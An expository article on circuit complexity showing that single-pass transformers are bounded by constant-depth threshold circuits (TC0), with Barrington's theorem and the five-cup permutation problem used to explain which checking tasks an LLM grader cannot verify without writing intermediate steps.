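# Checking tasks believed to lie beyond constant-depth threshold circuits

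## Circuits, transformers and what it means to check something in one pass

A grader is a language model that reads a task and a submission and judges whether the submission is correct. Suppose the task describes five cups in a row, with the red cup at the far left, and lists 500 swaps (positions 2 and 5, then positions 1 and 3, and so on). A student answers that the red cup ends up at the far left. The grader must answer yes or no immediately, without writing anything down first.

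A person would follow the red cup with a finger, which is easy but takes 500 steps in order. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, instead turns each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers and sends them all together through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of what other positions hold, and a small network then transforms the result. The verdict comes from one position in the last layer. A single pass is one run from input to verdict with no intermediate text. The model's builders fix the number of layers in advance, but the list of swaps can be any length.

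Circuit complexity, a branch of theoretical computer science, studies how big and how deep a network of simple gates must be to solve a problem. It provides the best tools for asking whether a fixed stack of layers can handle a list of any length. The theory describes what happens as the input length n increases while the number of layers stays the same, so it settles nothing about a particular length, such as 500 swaps. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (Strobl, Merrill and colleagues, 2023) defends this approach because a maximum length would make every problem finite, erasing many of the differences between classes of problems, and because the maximum that real models accept keeps rising.

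### Gates, size, depth and six classes

A Boolean circuit is a wiring diagram without loops. The input bits enter at one end (a fixed code turns text into bits), each gate computes one bit from the bits on its incoming wires, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of the circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the largest number of gates that a signal can pass through on its way to the answer, and the fan-in of a gate is the number of wires that enter it. If every gate fires as soon as its inputs arrive, depth measures running time and size measures the amount of hardware. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers better than older models of computation do because both circuits and transformers do a great deal of work in parallel in a fixed number of rounds.

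Besides AND, OR and NOT, the most important gate for transformers is the threshold gate, which takes any number of inputs and outputs 1 when at least a set number of them are 1. Many papers instead use majority gates, which output 1 when at least half of their inputs are 1. The choice makes no difference, because adding constant inputs to a majority gate changes how many of the original inputs must be 1. For example, a majority gate can check whether at least 3 of 10 bits are 1 if it has four extra inputs that are always 1. It then outputs 1 when at least 7 of its 14 inputs are 1, which happens exactly when at least 3 of the original 10 are.

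Six classes of problems mark out the territory. "Polynomial" means at most n^k for some fixed k.

| Class | What suffices to solve its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with NOT gates and with AND and OR gates of any fan-in | Does the word "error" occur anywhere in the text? |
| TC0 | The same, with threshold gates added | Did at least half of the voters vote yes? |
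| NC1 | Polynomial-size circuits of two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | After a list of swaps, is the red one of five cups at the far left? |
| L | A computer with working memory proportional to log n bits, enough for a few pointers into the input | On a map of two-way roads, does any route join two given towns? |
| NL | The same memory, plus guessing: the answer is yes if some series of guesses leads to yes | The same question for one-way roads |
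| P | A computer with running time polynomial in n | Can a given context-free grammar produce a given sentence? |

Each class contains the one before it:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

The first step is immediate, since AND and OR are threshold gates (all of the inputs, or at least one). The second step replaces each threshold gate with a circuit of two-input gates that adds up the gate's m input bits. A circuit of constant depth can turn any three numbers into two with the same total, where one holds the column sums without carries and the other holds the carries. Each round of this removes about a third of the numbers, so only two remain after a number of rounds proportional to log m. The circuit then adds those two and compares the total with the threshold. Replacing a constant number of threshold layers this way gives a circuit whose depth is a constant multiple of log n. Notes from the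 mathematics summer school IAS/PCMI (2000) leave this three-for-two proof as an exercise and give a different proof in full.

NC1 lies inside L because a computer can evaluate a circuit backwards from its output, one branch at a time. At each of the roughly log n levels, it needs only a few bits to remember which branch it is on and perhaps one finished result. L lies inside NL because a nondeterministic machine doesn't have to guess. NL lies inside P because a memory of c·log₂ n bits has only n^c possible contents, so a polynomial-time program can map every state of the machine and search for a path to an accepting state.

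The first inclusion is strict because majority has no AC0 circuits. None of the others is known to be strict. In August 2026, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed even TC0 = P as an open possibility, though few complexity theorists believe the two classes are equal.

### One recipe for all lengths

A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each input length n. Without a further condition, such a family can solve problems that no algorithm can. One example is deciding, given a string of n ones, whether the nth computer program ever halts. For each n the right answer is a single bit, so the nth circuit in a correct family can be either a circuit that always outputs 0 or one AND gate over all the inputs. This family has constant depth and tiny size, but nobody could build it, because nobody can work out which of the two circuits to use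 for each n.

A uniformity condition rules this out by requiring that "the same algorithm can generate the circuit" for each input length (*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, 2026). The strictest version in common use, DLOGTIME uniformity, requires that a machine can determine the type of any gate, and whether two given gates connect, in time proportional to log n. Uniform circuits are the natural match for a transformer because its weights stay the same however long the text is. The classes in the table are the uniform ones.

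### Reductions, and why "hard for NC1" matters

A reduction from problem A to problem B turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The reduction must be computable by very shallow circuits, such as those of AC0. B is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete if B also belongs to the class.

Suppose now that some problem H is hard for NC1 and that someone finds TC0 circuits for it. Take any problem A in NC1. Shallow circuits translate an instance of A into an instance of H, which is at most polynomially longer. Wire the output of the translator into the circuit for H. The depths add up to another constant and the size stays polynomial, so the combined circuit is a TC0 circuit for A. As A was arbitrary, all of NC1 has collapsed into TC0. Read the other way round: **a problem that is hard for NC1 lies outside TC0 unless TC0 = NC1.**

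The requirement that translations be shallow matters because whether a problem is complete depends on the kind of reduction, as *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) points out. If the translator could use polynomial time, it could solve the instance of A itself and output a known yes-instance or no-instance, and then almost any problem would count as hard.

Membership in NC1 doesn't show that a problem is hard, because every TC0 problem is in NC1 too. Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2026) make this caveat about nested majority votes in *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers*. In these votes, committees of three vote, their results feed further committees of three, and so on up to a single verdict. With n voters there are about log₃ n levels, each a few two-input gates deep, so the problem is in NC1. Proving hardness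 requires a reduction, which follows from an identity in the same paper. The majority of a, b and 0 is "a and b", and the majority of a, b and 1 is "a or b". Any NC1 circuit unfolds into a tree of ANDs and ORs with logarithmic depth and polynomially many leaves, with the NOTs pushed down to the inputs. Replacing each gate with a committee that has one fixed member turns this tree into a nested majority vote, so nested majority is complete for NC1.

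The five cups are also complete for NC1, through a much less obvious translation that David Barrington published in 1989. *Topology inside NC^1* (Allender, Pochuev and colleagues, 2026) puts it in a form close to the cup game. For every NC1 problem and every input length n, there is a polynomially long list of instructions, each of which reads one input bit and, depending on its value, either swaps two of five positions or leaves them alone. A marker that starts in the first position ends there exactly when the answer to the original problem is yes. Once the input is known, the instructions are a plain list of swaps, and the student's claim about the red cup encodes the original problem.

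Five is the smallest number of cups for which this works, because the rearrangements of three or four cups form solvable groups. For these groups, a constant-depth circuit needs no gates stronger than those that count modulo a fixed number.

Kolaitis and Sengupta list the result that a single pass decides only problems in TC0 if every number inside the model has a number of bits proportional to log n (log precision). So unless TC0 = NC1, no log-precision grader can judge five-cup lists of every length correctly in a single pass.

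### What a checking task is

A checking task is a yes/no property of a pair consisting of a task and a submission. The grader's input is the two texts together, and n is their combined length. The grader solves the checking task if its verdict is right for every pair. A grader that always rejects the claim "far left" is right on about four in five random lists of swaps, but it does not solve the checking task. Theorists also study how often a shallow circuit can be right. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates tasks on which every such circuit must get some inputs wrong, possibly a vanishing share, from tasks on which no such circuit can do better than guessing.

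Checking a bare answer to a deterministic computation can be no easier than doing the computation. If the computation ends in yes or no, a checker given the answer "yes" accepts exactly when the result is yes, so it also solves the problem. If there are five possible outcomes, five copies of the checker can run in parallel, one for each candidate answer, and the copy that accepts identifies the result. This adds only a constant to the depth, and it works for any polynomial number of possible answers. A TC0 checker for the final position of the red cup would therefore give a TC0 circuit that finds the position.

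The argument can fail for long answers, because there are too many candidates to try. No one knows a fast ordinary algorithm for finding a factor of a 600-digit number, but checking a proposed factor takes one division. The proposed factor contains information that shortens the work, while a short answer like "far left" contains almost none.

Showing the steps makes a submission much longer but lets a shallow circuit check it. Suppose the student writes the position of the red cup after every swap. If line 212 gives position 4 and swap 213 exchanges positions 4 and 1, then line 213 must give position 1. Each line depends only on the line before it and on one swap, so a circuit can test all 500 lines at once and combine the results with a single AND gate. AC0 is enough as long as every line is in a predictable place. The same is true for any polynomial-time program. In a full record of the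 program's memory, each cell depends on a few cells from the step before, so a shallow circuit can check all the cells in parallel.

The record may have some gaps. Between two written lines that are log₂ n swaps apart, the red cup has only 5^(log₂ n) conceivable routes, about n^2.32, and a polynomial-size circuit can test them all in parallel. Allender and colleagues repeat a counting argument of this kind a constant number of times to bridge gaps as long as any fixed power of log n. But a student cannot jump from the first swap to the last. A single note that the cup was in position 2 halfway through leaves the checker with two lists of 250 swaps instead of one of 500, and as n grows, checking half the list remains the same kind of problem as checking all of it.

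He and colleagues observed the difference between answering directly and writing out steps in small transformers trained to multiply sequences of 8 to 128 elements from a group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. Models that learned to write the running product after each element solved every length. When the experimenters erased that text just before the final answer, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, 1 in 60. These models wrote their own steps and could read the answer off the last line. Checking someone else's record takes more work because any line may contain a mistake, but shallow circuits can do both tasks.

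### How much fits inside TC0

TC0 circuits are more powerful than their constant depth might suggest. AC0 circuits, which also have constant depth, cannot compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in a string is odd. TC0 circuits can, because their threshold gates can test whether a string has at least k ones. A string has exactly k ones if it has at least k but not at least k + 1. The circuit checks this for every odd k in parallel and combines the results with an OR gate.

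A threshold circuit can also sort by counting. To sort n numbers, it compares every pair at once and counts, for each number, how many others are smaller, breaking ties by position in the list. That count gives the number's place in the sorted list.

A constant-depth threshold circuit can add n numbers of n bits each without working through a long chain of carries. It splits every number into blocks of log n bits. Within one block there are n numbers to add, each below n, so their total is below n². A threshold gate can compare this total with any fixed value if each bit is wired to the gate as many times as its place value within the block, and n² such comparisons in parallel determine the exact total. Each total is at most two blocks long, so the totals from the even-numbered blocks don't overlap and together form one long number. The totals from the odd-numbered blocks form another. The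 circuit then adds these two numbers, which even an AC0 circuit can do. The same method multiplies two integers, since their product is a sum of shifted copies of one of them.

Multiplying many integers together is harder, and division is about equally hard. Researchers knew from the mid-1980s that constant-depth threshold circuits could divide, but building those circuits took polynomial time. In 2001 William Hesse showed that division is in TC0 even under the stricter DLOGTIME uniformity condition, and the full version of the work was published jointly with Eric Allender and David Mix Barrington. The central idea is to store a number as its remainders modulo many small primes. The circuit then multiplies separately for each prime, using numbers small enough for a table of logarithms to turn products into sums. Most of the difficulty lies in converting the remainders back into ordinary digits.

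Constant-depth threshold circuits can also match brackets, with any number of bracket types. The nesting level at each position is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. It must never drop below zero and must end at zero. The partner of an opening bracket is the first later position at which the level returns to what it was before that bracket, and a circuit can look for all the partners at once and compare their types. A single pass can therefore, in principle, work out the structure of a deeply nested expression, but this doesn't mean it can evaluate the expression.

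A circuit for a problem does not guarantee that a transformer will learn the problem. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their internal lists of numbers may get longer as n grows, but real models don't have that much room. Training is a separate obstacle. Strobl and colleagues cite experiments in which transformers failed to learn parity on strings of 2 to 50 bits, although parity is in TC0 and theorists have built a transformer by hand that computes it. Liu and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on nested majority votes with 27 to 729 voters. Accuracy fell from 79.7% to 68.4% as the trees grew, and at every size it stayed within 0.3 percentage points of a baseline that saw only the overall share of yes votes. When the training also rewarded correct results for the intermediate committees, accuracy came close to perfect at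 27 and 81 voters. At those sizes, the models trained without this reward had therefore failed because of how they learned, not because they had too few layers.

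## Why one transformer pass is no stronger than a constant-depth threshold circuit

One can prove that a single pass stays inside TC0 by replacing each part of the transformer with a small circuit and then measuring the depth of the combined circuit. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) does this for transformers with ordinary attention. The short proof depends mainly on how little information each position in the text can hold.

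### What one layer computes

Before the first layer, each position i holds a vector h_i, a list of numbers that depends only on the token at that position and on i itself. A layer then updates all n vectors at the same time:

1. For every pair of positions i and j, it computes a score s(h_i, h_j), which sets how much j contributes to i. In a standard transformer, the score is the exponential of a weighted sum of products of entries of h_i and h_j.
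2. For each position i, it adds up the n scores to get a total Z_i.
3. It computes a weighted average a_i of all the vectors, in which h_j has the weight s(h_i, h_j)/Z_i.
4. A function f combines a_i with the old h_i to give the new h_i. Here f stands for the feed-forward network and the rescaling around it.

For example, suppose three positions hold the single numbers 0, 4 and 8, and their scores for some position i are 1, 1 and 2. The scores sum to 4, so the weighted average is (1·0 + 1·4 + 2·8)/4 = 5.

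Real layers compute several such averages in parallel, each with its own scores, and f combines them. In models that generate text, a position receives nothing from later positions, which is equivalent to setting their scores to zero.

Merrill and Sabharwal assume that each vector fits in c·log₂ n bits, for some constant c. Telling n positions apart takes log₂ n bits (17 bits for a text of 131,072 tokens). A vector of this size can therefore store a few pointers into the text and some facts about it, but not the text itself.

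Without any such limit, the theorem would be false. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith, 2021) considers transformers that calculate with exact fractions of any length and in which f can be any function whose output isn't much longer than its input. These transformers can solve every problem, including those that no algorithm can solve. For example, position i can contribute 1 divided by the ith prime number if its token is 1, and nothing if its token is 0. For the text 101, the sum is 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10. The denominator is 2·5, so the ones must be in the first and third positions. The sum therefore encodes the whole text, and f can map it directly to the answer.

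### Replacing short computations with lookup tables

A function that reads only c·log₂ n bits has 2^(c·log₂ n) = n^c possible inputs, so a polynomial-size circuit can store the answer for every input. The circuit needs only three levels of gates. NOT gates negate the input bits. Each possible input has an AND gate that outputs 1 only on that input. Each output bit has an OR gate that takes the OR of the AND gates for all inputs on which that bit should be 1. With 20 input bits, the circuit has about a million AND gates.

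Exponentials, division and the whole feed-forward network each take depth 3, and so would any function used in their place. A lookup table can multiply two numbers of c·log₂ n bits, even though AC0 circuits cannot multiply two n-bit numbers.

The circuit can compute the starting vectors, the scores and the function f with lookup tables. A score depends on two vectors, so its table has n^(2c) entries, and the circuit contains one copy of the table for each of the n² pairs of positions. But the sums depend on all n positions, so a table for the weighted average would need about n^(cn) entries, which grows faster than any polynomial.

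### Adding n numbers

Computers usually store a number in floating-point form, as m·2^e, where m and e are integers. Merrill and Sabharwal give half of the bits to m and half to e. To add n of these numbers, the circuit first turns them into integers by multiplying them all by the same large power of two, which lookup tables can do. The exponent has at most (c/2)·log₂ n bits, so its value is at most about n^(c/2), and the resulting integers have only polynomially many bits. For 16-bit numbers with 8-bit exponents, they have a few hundred bits.

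The block method described earlier then adds these integers exactly in constant depth. A few more levels of gates find the leading 1 of the sum, keep the bits that fit, and record how many were cut off. If each number has p bits, this rounding introduces a relative error of at most 2^(−p/2+2).

This addition is the only part of the proof that needs threshold gates. AND, OR and NOT gates do everything else.

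### Stacking the layers

The rest of the proof is an induction over the layers. A depth-3 circuit computes the starting vectors. If a circuit computes all the vectors that enter a layer, adding the following levels to it gives a circuit that computes the vectors that leave the layer, where d⊕ is the depth of the circuit that adds n numbers.

| Part of the layer | Depth |
|---|---|
| Scores for all pairs of positions | 3 |
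| Total score for each position | d⊕ |
| Each vector multiplied by its weight | 3 |
| Sum of the weighted vectors | d⊕ |
| The function f | 3 |

Each layer adds 9 + 2d⊕ to the depth. A transformer with d layers therefore has a threshold circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d.

All positions and all attention heads work in parallel, so a longer text or more heads make the circuit larger but not deeper.

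For a model with 100 layers, the depth is 903 + 200·d⊕. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that d⊕ is constant but don't give its value. Very shallow circuits can add integers. *Constant-Depth and Subcubic-Size Threshold Circuits for Matrix Multiplication* (2020), for example, uses depth-2 circuits for the sums it needs. The conversions to and from floating-point form take several more levels. If d⊕ is 10, the 100-layer model has a circuit of depth 2,903, whether the text has a thousand tokens or a million.

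This circuit has polynomial size but is too large to build. Consider a model whose vectors contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits at each position. For a text of 131,072 tokens, c is about 3,855, and a lookup table that reads just one vector has n^3855 entries. The proof is still sound because the theorem requires only that the size be polynomial. Circuits that carry out the arithmetic directly are far smaller.

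### From saturated attention to uniform circuits

The first results of this kind were about hard attention, in which each position copies from the single position with the highest score. Such transformers stay within AC0 and so cannot compute majority, although trained transformers can count. Merrill and colleagues therefore studied saturated attention, which averages equally over all positions that tie for the highest score. They showed that saturated transformers can compute majority but stay within TC0 if they use floating-point numbers. They considered saturated attention realistic because attention in trained language models such as RoBERTa and T5 is approximately saturated.

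The lookup tables of 2022 made this restriction unnecessary, since a table can hold any scoring function. Merrill and Sabharwal also made the circuits uniform, assuming that s and f can be computed in memory proportional to log n, as they can in real transformers. A machine with that much memory can then print the circuit for any n. To print a lookup table, it goes through the n^c possible inputs, computes the answer to each and writes down the matching wires. It needs to store only the current input and its place in the circuit.

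*A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) tightened this to the strict DLOGTIME uniformity condition for models whose weights stay the same at every input length. Circuits that meet this condition are equivalent to FO(M), first-order logic with majority quantifiers.

The stricter condition implies, without any unproved assumption, that no log-precision transformer can compute the permanent of every table of zeros and ones in a single pass. If the table lists which of n workers can do which of n jobs, the permanent is the number of ways to give each worker a different job that they can do. Complexity theorists had already proved that uniform TC0 circuits cannot compute it.

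The same paper also shows that evaluating any log-precision transformer reduces to a single integer division, because integer division is complete for uniform TC0. For any input, simple first-order formulas define two integers, and one particular bit of their quotient is the transformer's yes-or-no output.

### What happens with fewer bits or more

Real models store numbers in 16 bits, or in 8 or 4 to save memory, and the number of bits doesn't change as the text gets longer. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that if the number of bits is constant, a single pass can solve only problems in AC0, even if the vectors have polynomially many entries.

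Their proof treats a sum as a running total that the model rounds after each addition. With a constant number of bits, the total can take only a constant number of values, so the process is a small finite-state machine. Adding the same number to a larger total never gives a smaller result, even after rounding. A machine that preserves order in this way cannot cycle through its states, which it would need to do to track whether a count is odd or even. AC0 circuits can simulate any finite-state machine that cannot cycle, so they can compute the rounded sum.

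Constant precision also limits how widely attention can spread. The weights for one position add up to 1, and every number format has a smallest positive value. In Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on logic, this gives a limit of 2^(2^p) positions with nonzero weight when numbers have p bits. They also estimated how long a text can be before perfectly even attention rounds to zero:

| Number format | Longest text for even attention |
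|---|---|
| 8-bit floating point | about 2,000 tokens |
| float16 | about 67 million tokens |
| bfloat16, another 16-bit format | 2^134 tokens |

In both 16-bit formats, the breakdown comes at lengths well beyond ordinary use, which is the main reason to prefer log precision as a model of real transformers. In theory, a constant-precision transformer cannot recognise a run of a's followed by equally many b's, yet real transformers learn an even harder version of this task. The TC0 bound applies to both models because constant precision is a special case of log precision.

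The difference matters for some simple checking tasks, such as whether the total on a long invoice is right. *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2024) models 4-bit and 8-bit formats as constant precision and 32-bit numbers as log precision, since 32 is about twice log₂ of 100,000, a typical maximum text length at the time. It proves that a log-precision transformer of one fixed size can add any number of integers. A constant-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers would have to grow faster than any polynomial to do the same, because it could then compute majority by adding up votes, and computing majority requires that growth.

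Their experiments are consistent with this. They trained small transformers from scratch and also tested Meta's open-weight LLaMA-3.1-8B Instruct (2024). At low precision, the models added two numbers adequately, but their performance fell substantially on sums of many numbers and on multiplication.

Extra bits of precision don't take a transformer out of TC0. The proof above fails with more than logarithmic precision because the lookup tables become too large. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (Chiang, 2024) replaces the tables with arithmetic circuits that work even if every number has polynomially many bits. To compute the exponential, the circuit adds the first terms of the exponential's power series, and the number of terms is proportional to the number of bits. The powers are computed with the circuits for multiplying many integers that also made division possible in TC0.

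Sums need a new method because exponents with polynomially many bits would turn some numbers into exponentially long integers. Chiang sorts the numbers into blocks of similar magnitude and adds each block exactly. The gaps between blocks are wide enough that the largest block determines the rounded result, except in a tie, which the sign of the next block may settle. This proof relies on the actual operations of a transformer and would not work for an arbitrary f, so it doesn't contradict the result that exact fractions can solve everything.

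Chiang also covers softmax transformers that compute with exact real numbers. If such a transformer's final output is always at least 2^(−q(n)) away from zero, for some polynomial q, the problem it decides is in TC0.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that these upper limits are exact for transformers that receive polynomially many blank tokens as extra workspace. Such transformers compute exactly AC0 with constant precision and exactly TC0 with logarithmic precision. Provided that each position has at least about log n bits in total, more bits or wider vectors add no power. Depth does add power. If the number of layers grows with log n, so does the depth of the circuit, and the argument no longer places the transformer in TC0.

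### Rounding after every addition

Merrill and Sabharwal, like Chiang, assume that the model adds n numbers exactly and rounds once at the end. Real computers round along the way, which can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. *On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (2026) uses this left-to-right addition and covers most practical formats, including bfloat16 and 8-bit floating point.

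When a sum is rounded at every step, each total depends on the one before, and a constant-depth circuit may be unable to shorten this chain of n steps. Li and colleagues proved that log-precision transformers still stay within TC0 if they use fixed-point numbers, which have no exponent. They left open whether the same is true of floating-point numbers. The exact results of Svete and colleagues also assume fixed-point arithmetic, so they don't settle the question.

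This is a real but narrow gap in the proof. A transformer could compute a function outside TC0 this way only if its rounding errors contributed usefully to the computation.

### What follows for a deployed grader

Any transformer with d layers and at most c·log₂ n bits at each position, where n is the input length, can be simulated by threshold circuits with depth 3 + (9 + 2d⊕)d and a number of gates polynomial in n. For each n, a single circuit gives the same answer as the transformer on every input of that length.

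A deployed model accepts texts only up to some maximum length, such as the 256,000 tokens in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example. The theorem rules out no checking task within a fixed maximum length, because a depth-3 lookup table could store the right verdict for every possible input. The limit applies only to texts of unbounded length. If a checking task lies outside TC0, every transformer of this kind gives a wrong verdict on at least one input at each of infinitely many lengths. If a transformer erred at only finitely many lengths, a circuit family could correct those errors with lookup tables, and the task would be in TC0.

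This holds for all weights, so more training or better data can't remove the limit. But the theorem doesn't give the input length at which errors begin or their frequency. Errors could begin only at lengths far beyond any text the model will ever read. In the cup-swap example, one can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which reduces a million swaps to a single rearrangement in 20 rounds. A model with 100 layers has more layers than that, and the theorem doesn't rule out that it could check every list that fits into its input.

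The theorem is also only an upper limit, so a particular transformer may be much weaker than TC0. Comparing two strings, as a grader does when it matches a submission against a reference answer, is easy even for AC0 circuits, but *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) proves that transformers with too little precision cannot do it. The proof uses communication complexity, which studies how many bits two parties must exchange to solve a problem together. The paper also constructs a transformer that can compare the strings with very small attention vectors, using careful low-precision arithmetic to keep rounding from destroying information.

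Detailed instructions in the prompt can help a grader, but they cannot take it beyond constant-depth threshold circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal designed a transformer with 2d layers that can evaluate any threshold circuit of depth d written out in its input. With 100 layers, it could follow instructions equivalent to a circuit of depth 50. But the instructions are part of the input, so the theorem still applies. Even if an expert wrote a separate rubric of polynomial length for each length of submission, the grader could solve only problems in non-uniform TC0, where a single algorithm need not generate the circuits for all lengths.

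The proof assumes that the grader gives its verdict without writing anything first. If the grader writes a token and reads it back, the circuit needs another full set of layers to process that token. The circuit's depth then grows with the amount of text the grader writes, so the bound for a single pass no longer applies.

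## Checking the result of a long sequence of permutations

A permutation of five objects specifies, for each position from 1 to 5, the position to which the object there moves. There are 5·4·3·2·1 = 120 such permutations, and they form the symmetric group S5. In cycle notation, (1 3 5 4 2) moves the object in position 1 to position 3, the one in 3 to 5, the one in 5 to 4, the one in 4 to 2 and the one in 2 to 1. The permutation (1 2) swaps the objects in positions 1 and 2 and leaves the other three where they are.

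We compose permutations from left to right. For example, (1 2) followed by (2 3) moves the object in position 1 to 2 and then to 3. The object in position 2 moves to 1 and stays there. The object in position 3 stays in place during the first swap and then moves to 2. The result is (1 3 2). In the opposite order, the same swaps give (1 2 3), so the order matters.

Any permutation of five objects can be made with at most four swaps. Different series of swaps can produce the same permutation, but their lengths are either all even or all odd. The 60 even permutations form the alternating group A5. Every five-cycle, such as (1 3 5 4 2), can be made with four swaps, so A5 contains all the five-cycles.

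The grader reads n permutations and a claimed final arrangement, and must decide whether the claim is right. Let c be the permutation that takes the starting arrangement to the claimed one. If the grader appends the inverse of c to the list, the whole list returns every object to its starting place exactly when the claim is right. Checking the claim is therefore the same problem as deciding whether a product of permutations is the identity, which is the word problem of S5.

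This problem is in NC1 because combining neighbouring permutations in pairs takes about log₂ n rounds. Barrington's theorem implies that every other problem in NC1 reduces to it.

### Barrington's theorem

In 1983 Borodin, Dolev, Fich and Paul studied machines with a fixed number of memory states that follow a list of instructions prepared in advance. Each instruction reads one input bit and changes the state accordingly. They conjectured that these machines cannot compute majority with polynomially many instructions, because they seem to have nowhere to keep a count. Barrington disproved the conjecture in *Bounded Width Branching Programs* (1986) by showing that five states are enough to compute majority and everything else in NC1.

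The proof turns a circuit into a program, which is a list of instructions. Each instruction specifies one input bit, a permutation to apply if the bit is 1, and another to apply if it is 0. The product of the applied permutations is the identity if the circuit outputs 0 and some fixed five-cycle if it outputs 1. The version below follows a lecture by Barrington (2019), *NC1 and Barrington’s Theorem*, with one simplification.

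A single input bit requires only one instruction, which applies (1 2 3 4 5) if the bit is 1 and does nothing if it is 0.

Any five-cycle can stand for 1. Renaming position 2 as 3, 3 as 5 and 5 as 2 in every instruction replaces (1 2 3 4 5) with (1 3 5 4 2). It leaves the identity unchanged and does not lengthen the program.

For NOT, we start with a program whose result is the five-cycle α when A is true and the identity when A is false. We change its last instruction so that it also applies α⁻¹, which undoes α. The result is now the identity when A is true and α⁻¹ when A is false, so this is a program for NOT A of the same length.

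AND is the hard part, and it works because permutations don't always commute. Let α = (1 2 3 4 5) and β = (1 3 5 4 2). Renaming lets a program for A produce either α or α⁻¹, and a program for B produce either β or β⁻¹. The program for AND runs four of these in a row: A with α, B with β, A with α⁻¹, and B with β⁻¹.

| A | B | Permutations applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | identity |
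| 0 | 1 | β, β⁻¹ | identity |
| 1 | 0 | α, α⁻¹ | identity |
| 1 | 1 | α, β, α⁻¹, β⁻¹ | (1 3 2 5 4) |

The product αβα⁻¹β⁻¹ is the commutator of α and β. If the two permutations commuted, everything would cancel in the last row as well. One can check that it doesn't by following each object:

| Start | After α | After β | After α⁻¹ | After β⁻¹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
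| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The result is another five-cycle, so it can be an input to the next AND gate. An OR gate is an AND gate with NOTs on its inputs and output, and the NOTs don't make the sequence of permutations longer.

Each level of gates multiplies the length of the program by at most 4, so a circuit of depth d becomes a program of at most 4^d instructions. An NC1 circuit has depth c·log₂ n for some constant c, so its program has at most 4^(c·log₂ n) = n^(2c) instructions, which is polynomial in n. For example, a tree of AND gates over 1,024 bits has depth 10, and its program has 4^10 = 1,048,576 instructions. Cai and Lipton (1994), in *Subquadratic Simulations of Balanced Formulae by Branching Programs*, reduced the length for a balanced formula of size s from about s² to about s^1.81, which would be roughly 280,000 instructions for this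 tree.

Each instruction reads a single input bit, which determines its permutation. A very shallow circuit can therefore turn any instance of any NC1 problem into a list of permutations. Applied in order, these permutations return every object to its starting place if the answer is no, and produce a five-cycle if the answer is yes. Because a five-cycle moves every object, finding where one object ends up is as hard as finding where all five do. The proof uses only even permutations, so the word problem of A5 is also complete for NC1.

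A short argument extends the hardness from specially constructed lists to random ones. Given a list g₁, g₂, …, gₙ, one can pick random permutations r₁, …, rₙ and replace g₁ with g₁r₁, g₂ with r₁⁻¹g₂r₂, and so on up to rₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙrₙ. The new entries are completely random, but their product is the old one followed by rₙ, which is easy to undo. If a model could compute the final arrangement in a single pass for 60% of random lists at every length, one could scramble any list many times, run the model on each version, undo each rₙ and take a majority vote, which would be right with overwhelming probability. Threshold circuits can do all of this, so non-uniform TC0 would contain NC1. If non-uniform TC0 does not contain NC1, no fixed model can stay above 60% on random lists as they grow, though the argument doesn't give a length at which accuracy must fall.

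### Why five objects and not four

The AND construction needs commutators of commutators, nested as deeply as the circuit. In solvable groups, these are always the identity after a fixed number of levels. With three objects, for example, the commutator of any two permutations is a rotation or the identity. These all commute with each other, so commutators at the second level are always the identity. With four objects, this happens at the third level. In S5, the commutators generate A5, and the commutators within A5 generate all of A5 again, so nested commutators can differ from the identity at any depth.

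Solvability also makes it possible to check long lists in constant depth. For three cups, let r move each cup one place to the right, with the last cup going to the front, and let s swap positions 2 and 3. Each of the six permutations of the cups is some number of rotations followed by at most one s. Doing s and then r has the same effect as doing r backwards and then s, so every s can be moved to the end of the list if each rotation changes direction once for every s it passes.

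So a circuit can count, for each position in the list, how many times s occurs earlier. It reverses each rotation that follows an odd number of s's, adds up all the rotations modulo 3, and checks whether the total number of s's is even. For example, take the list "swap 1 and 3, rotate, swap 1 and 3, rotate". The swap of 1 and 3 is r followed by s, so the list has four rotations, with 0, 1, 1 and 2 earlier occurrences of s. Reversing the second and third gives a total of 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and s occurs twice, so the cups end where they started. Each step only requires counting, which a threshold circuit can do in constant depth for a list of any length. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) sketch a similar algorithm for S3 in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*. Four cups need a few more rounds of counting.

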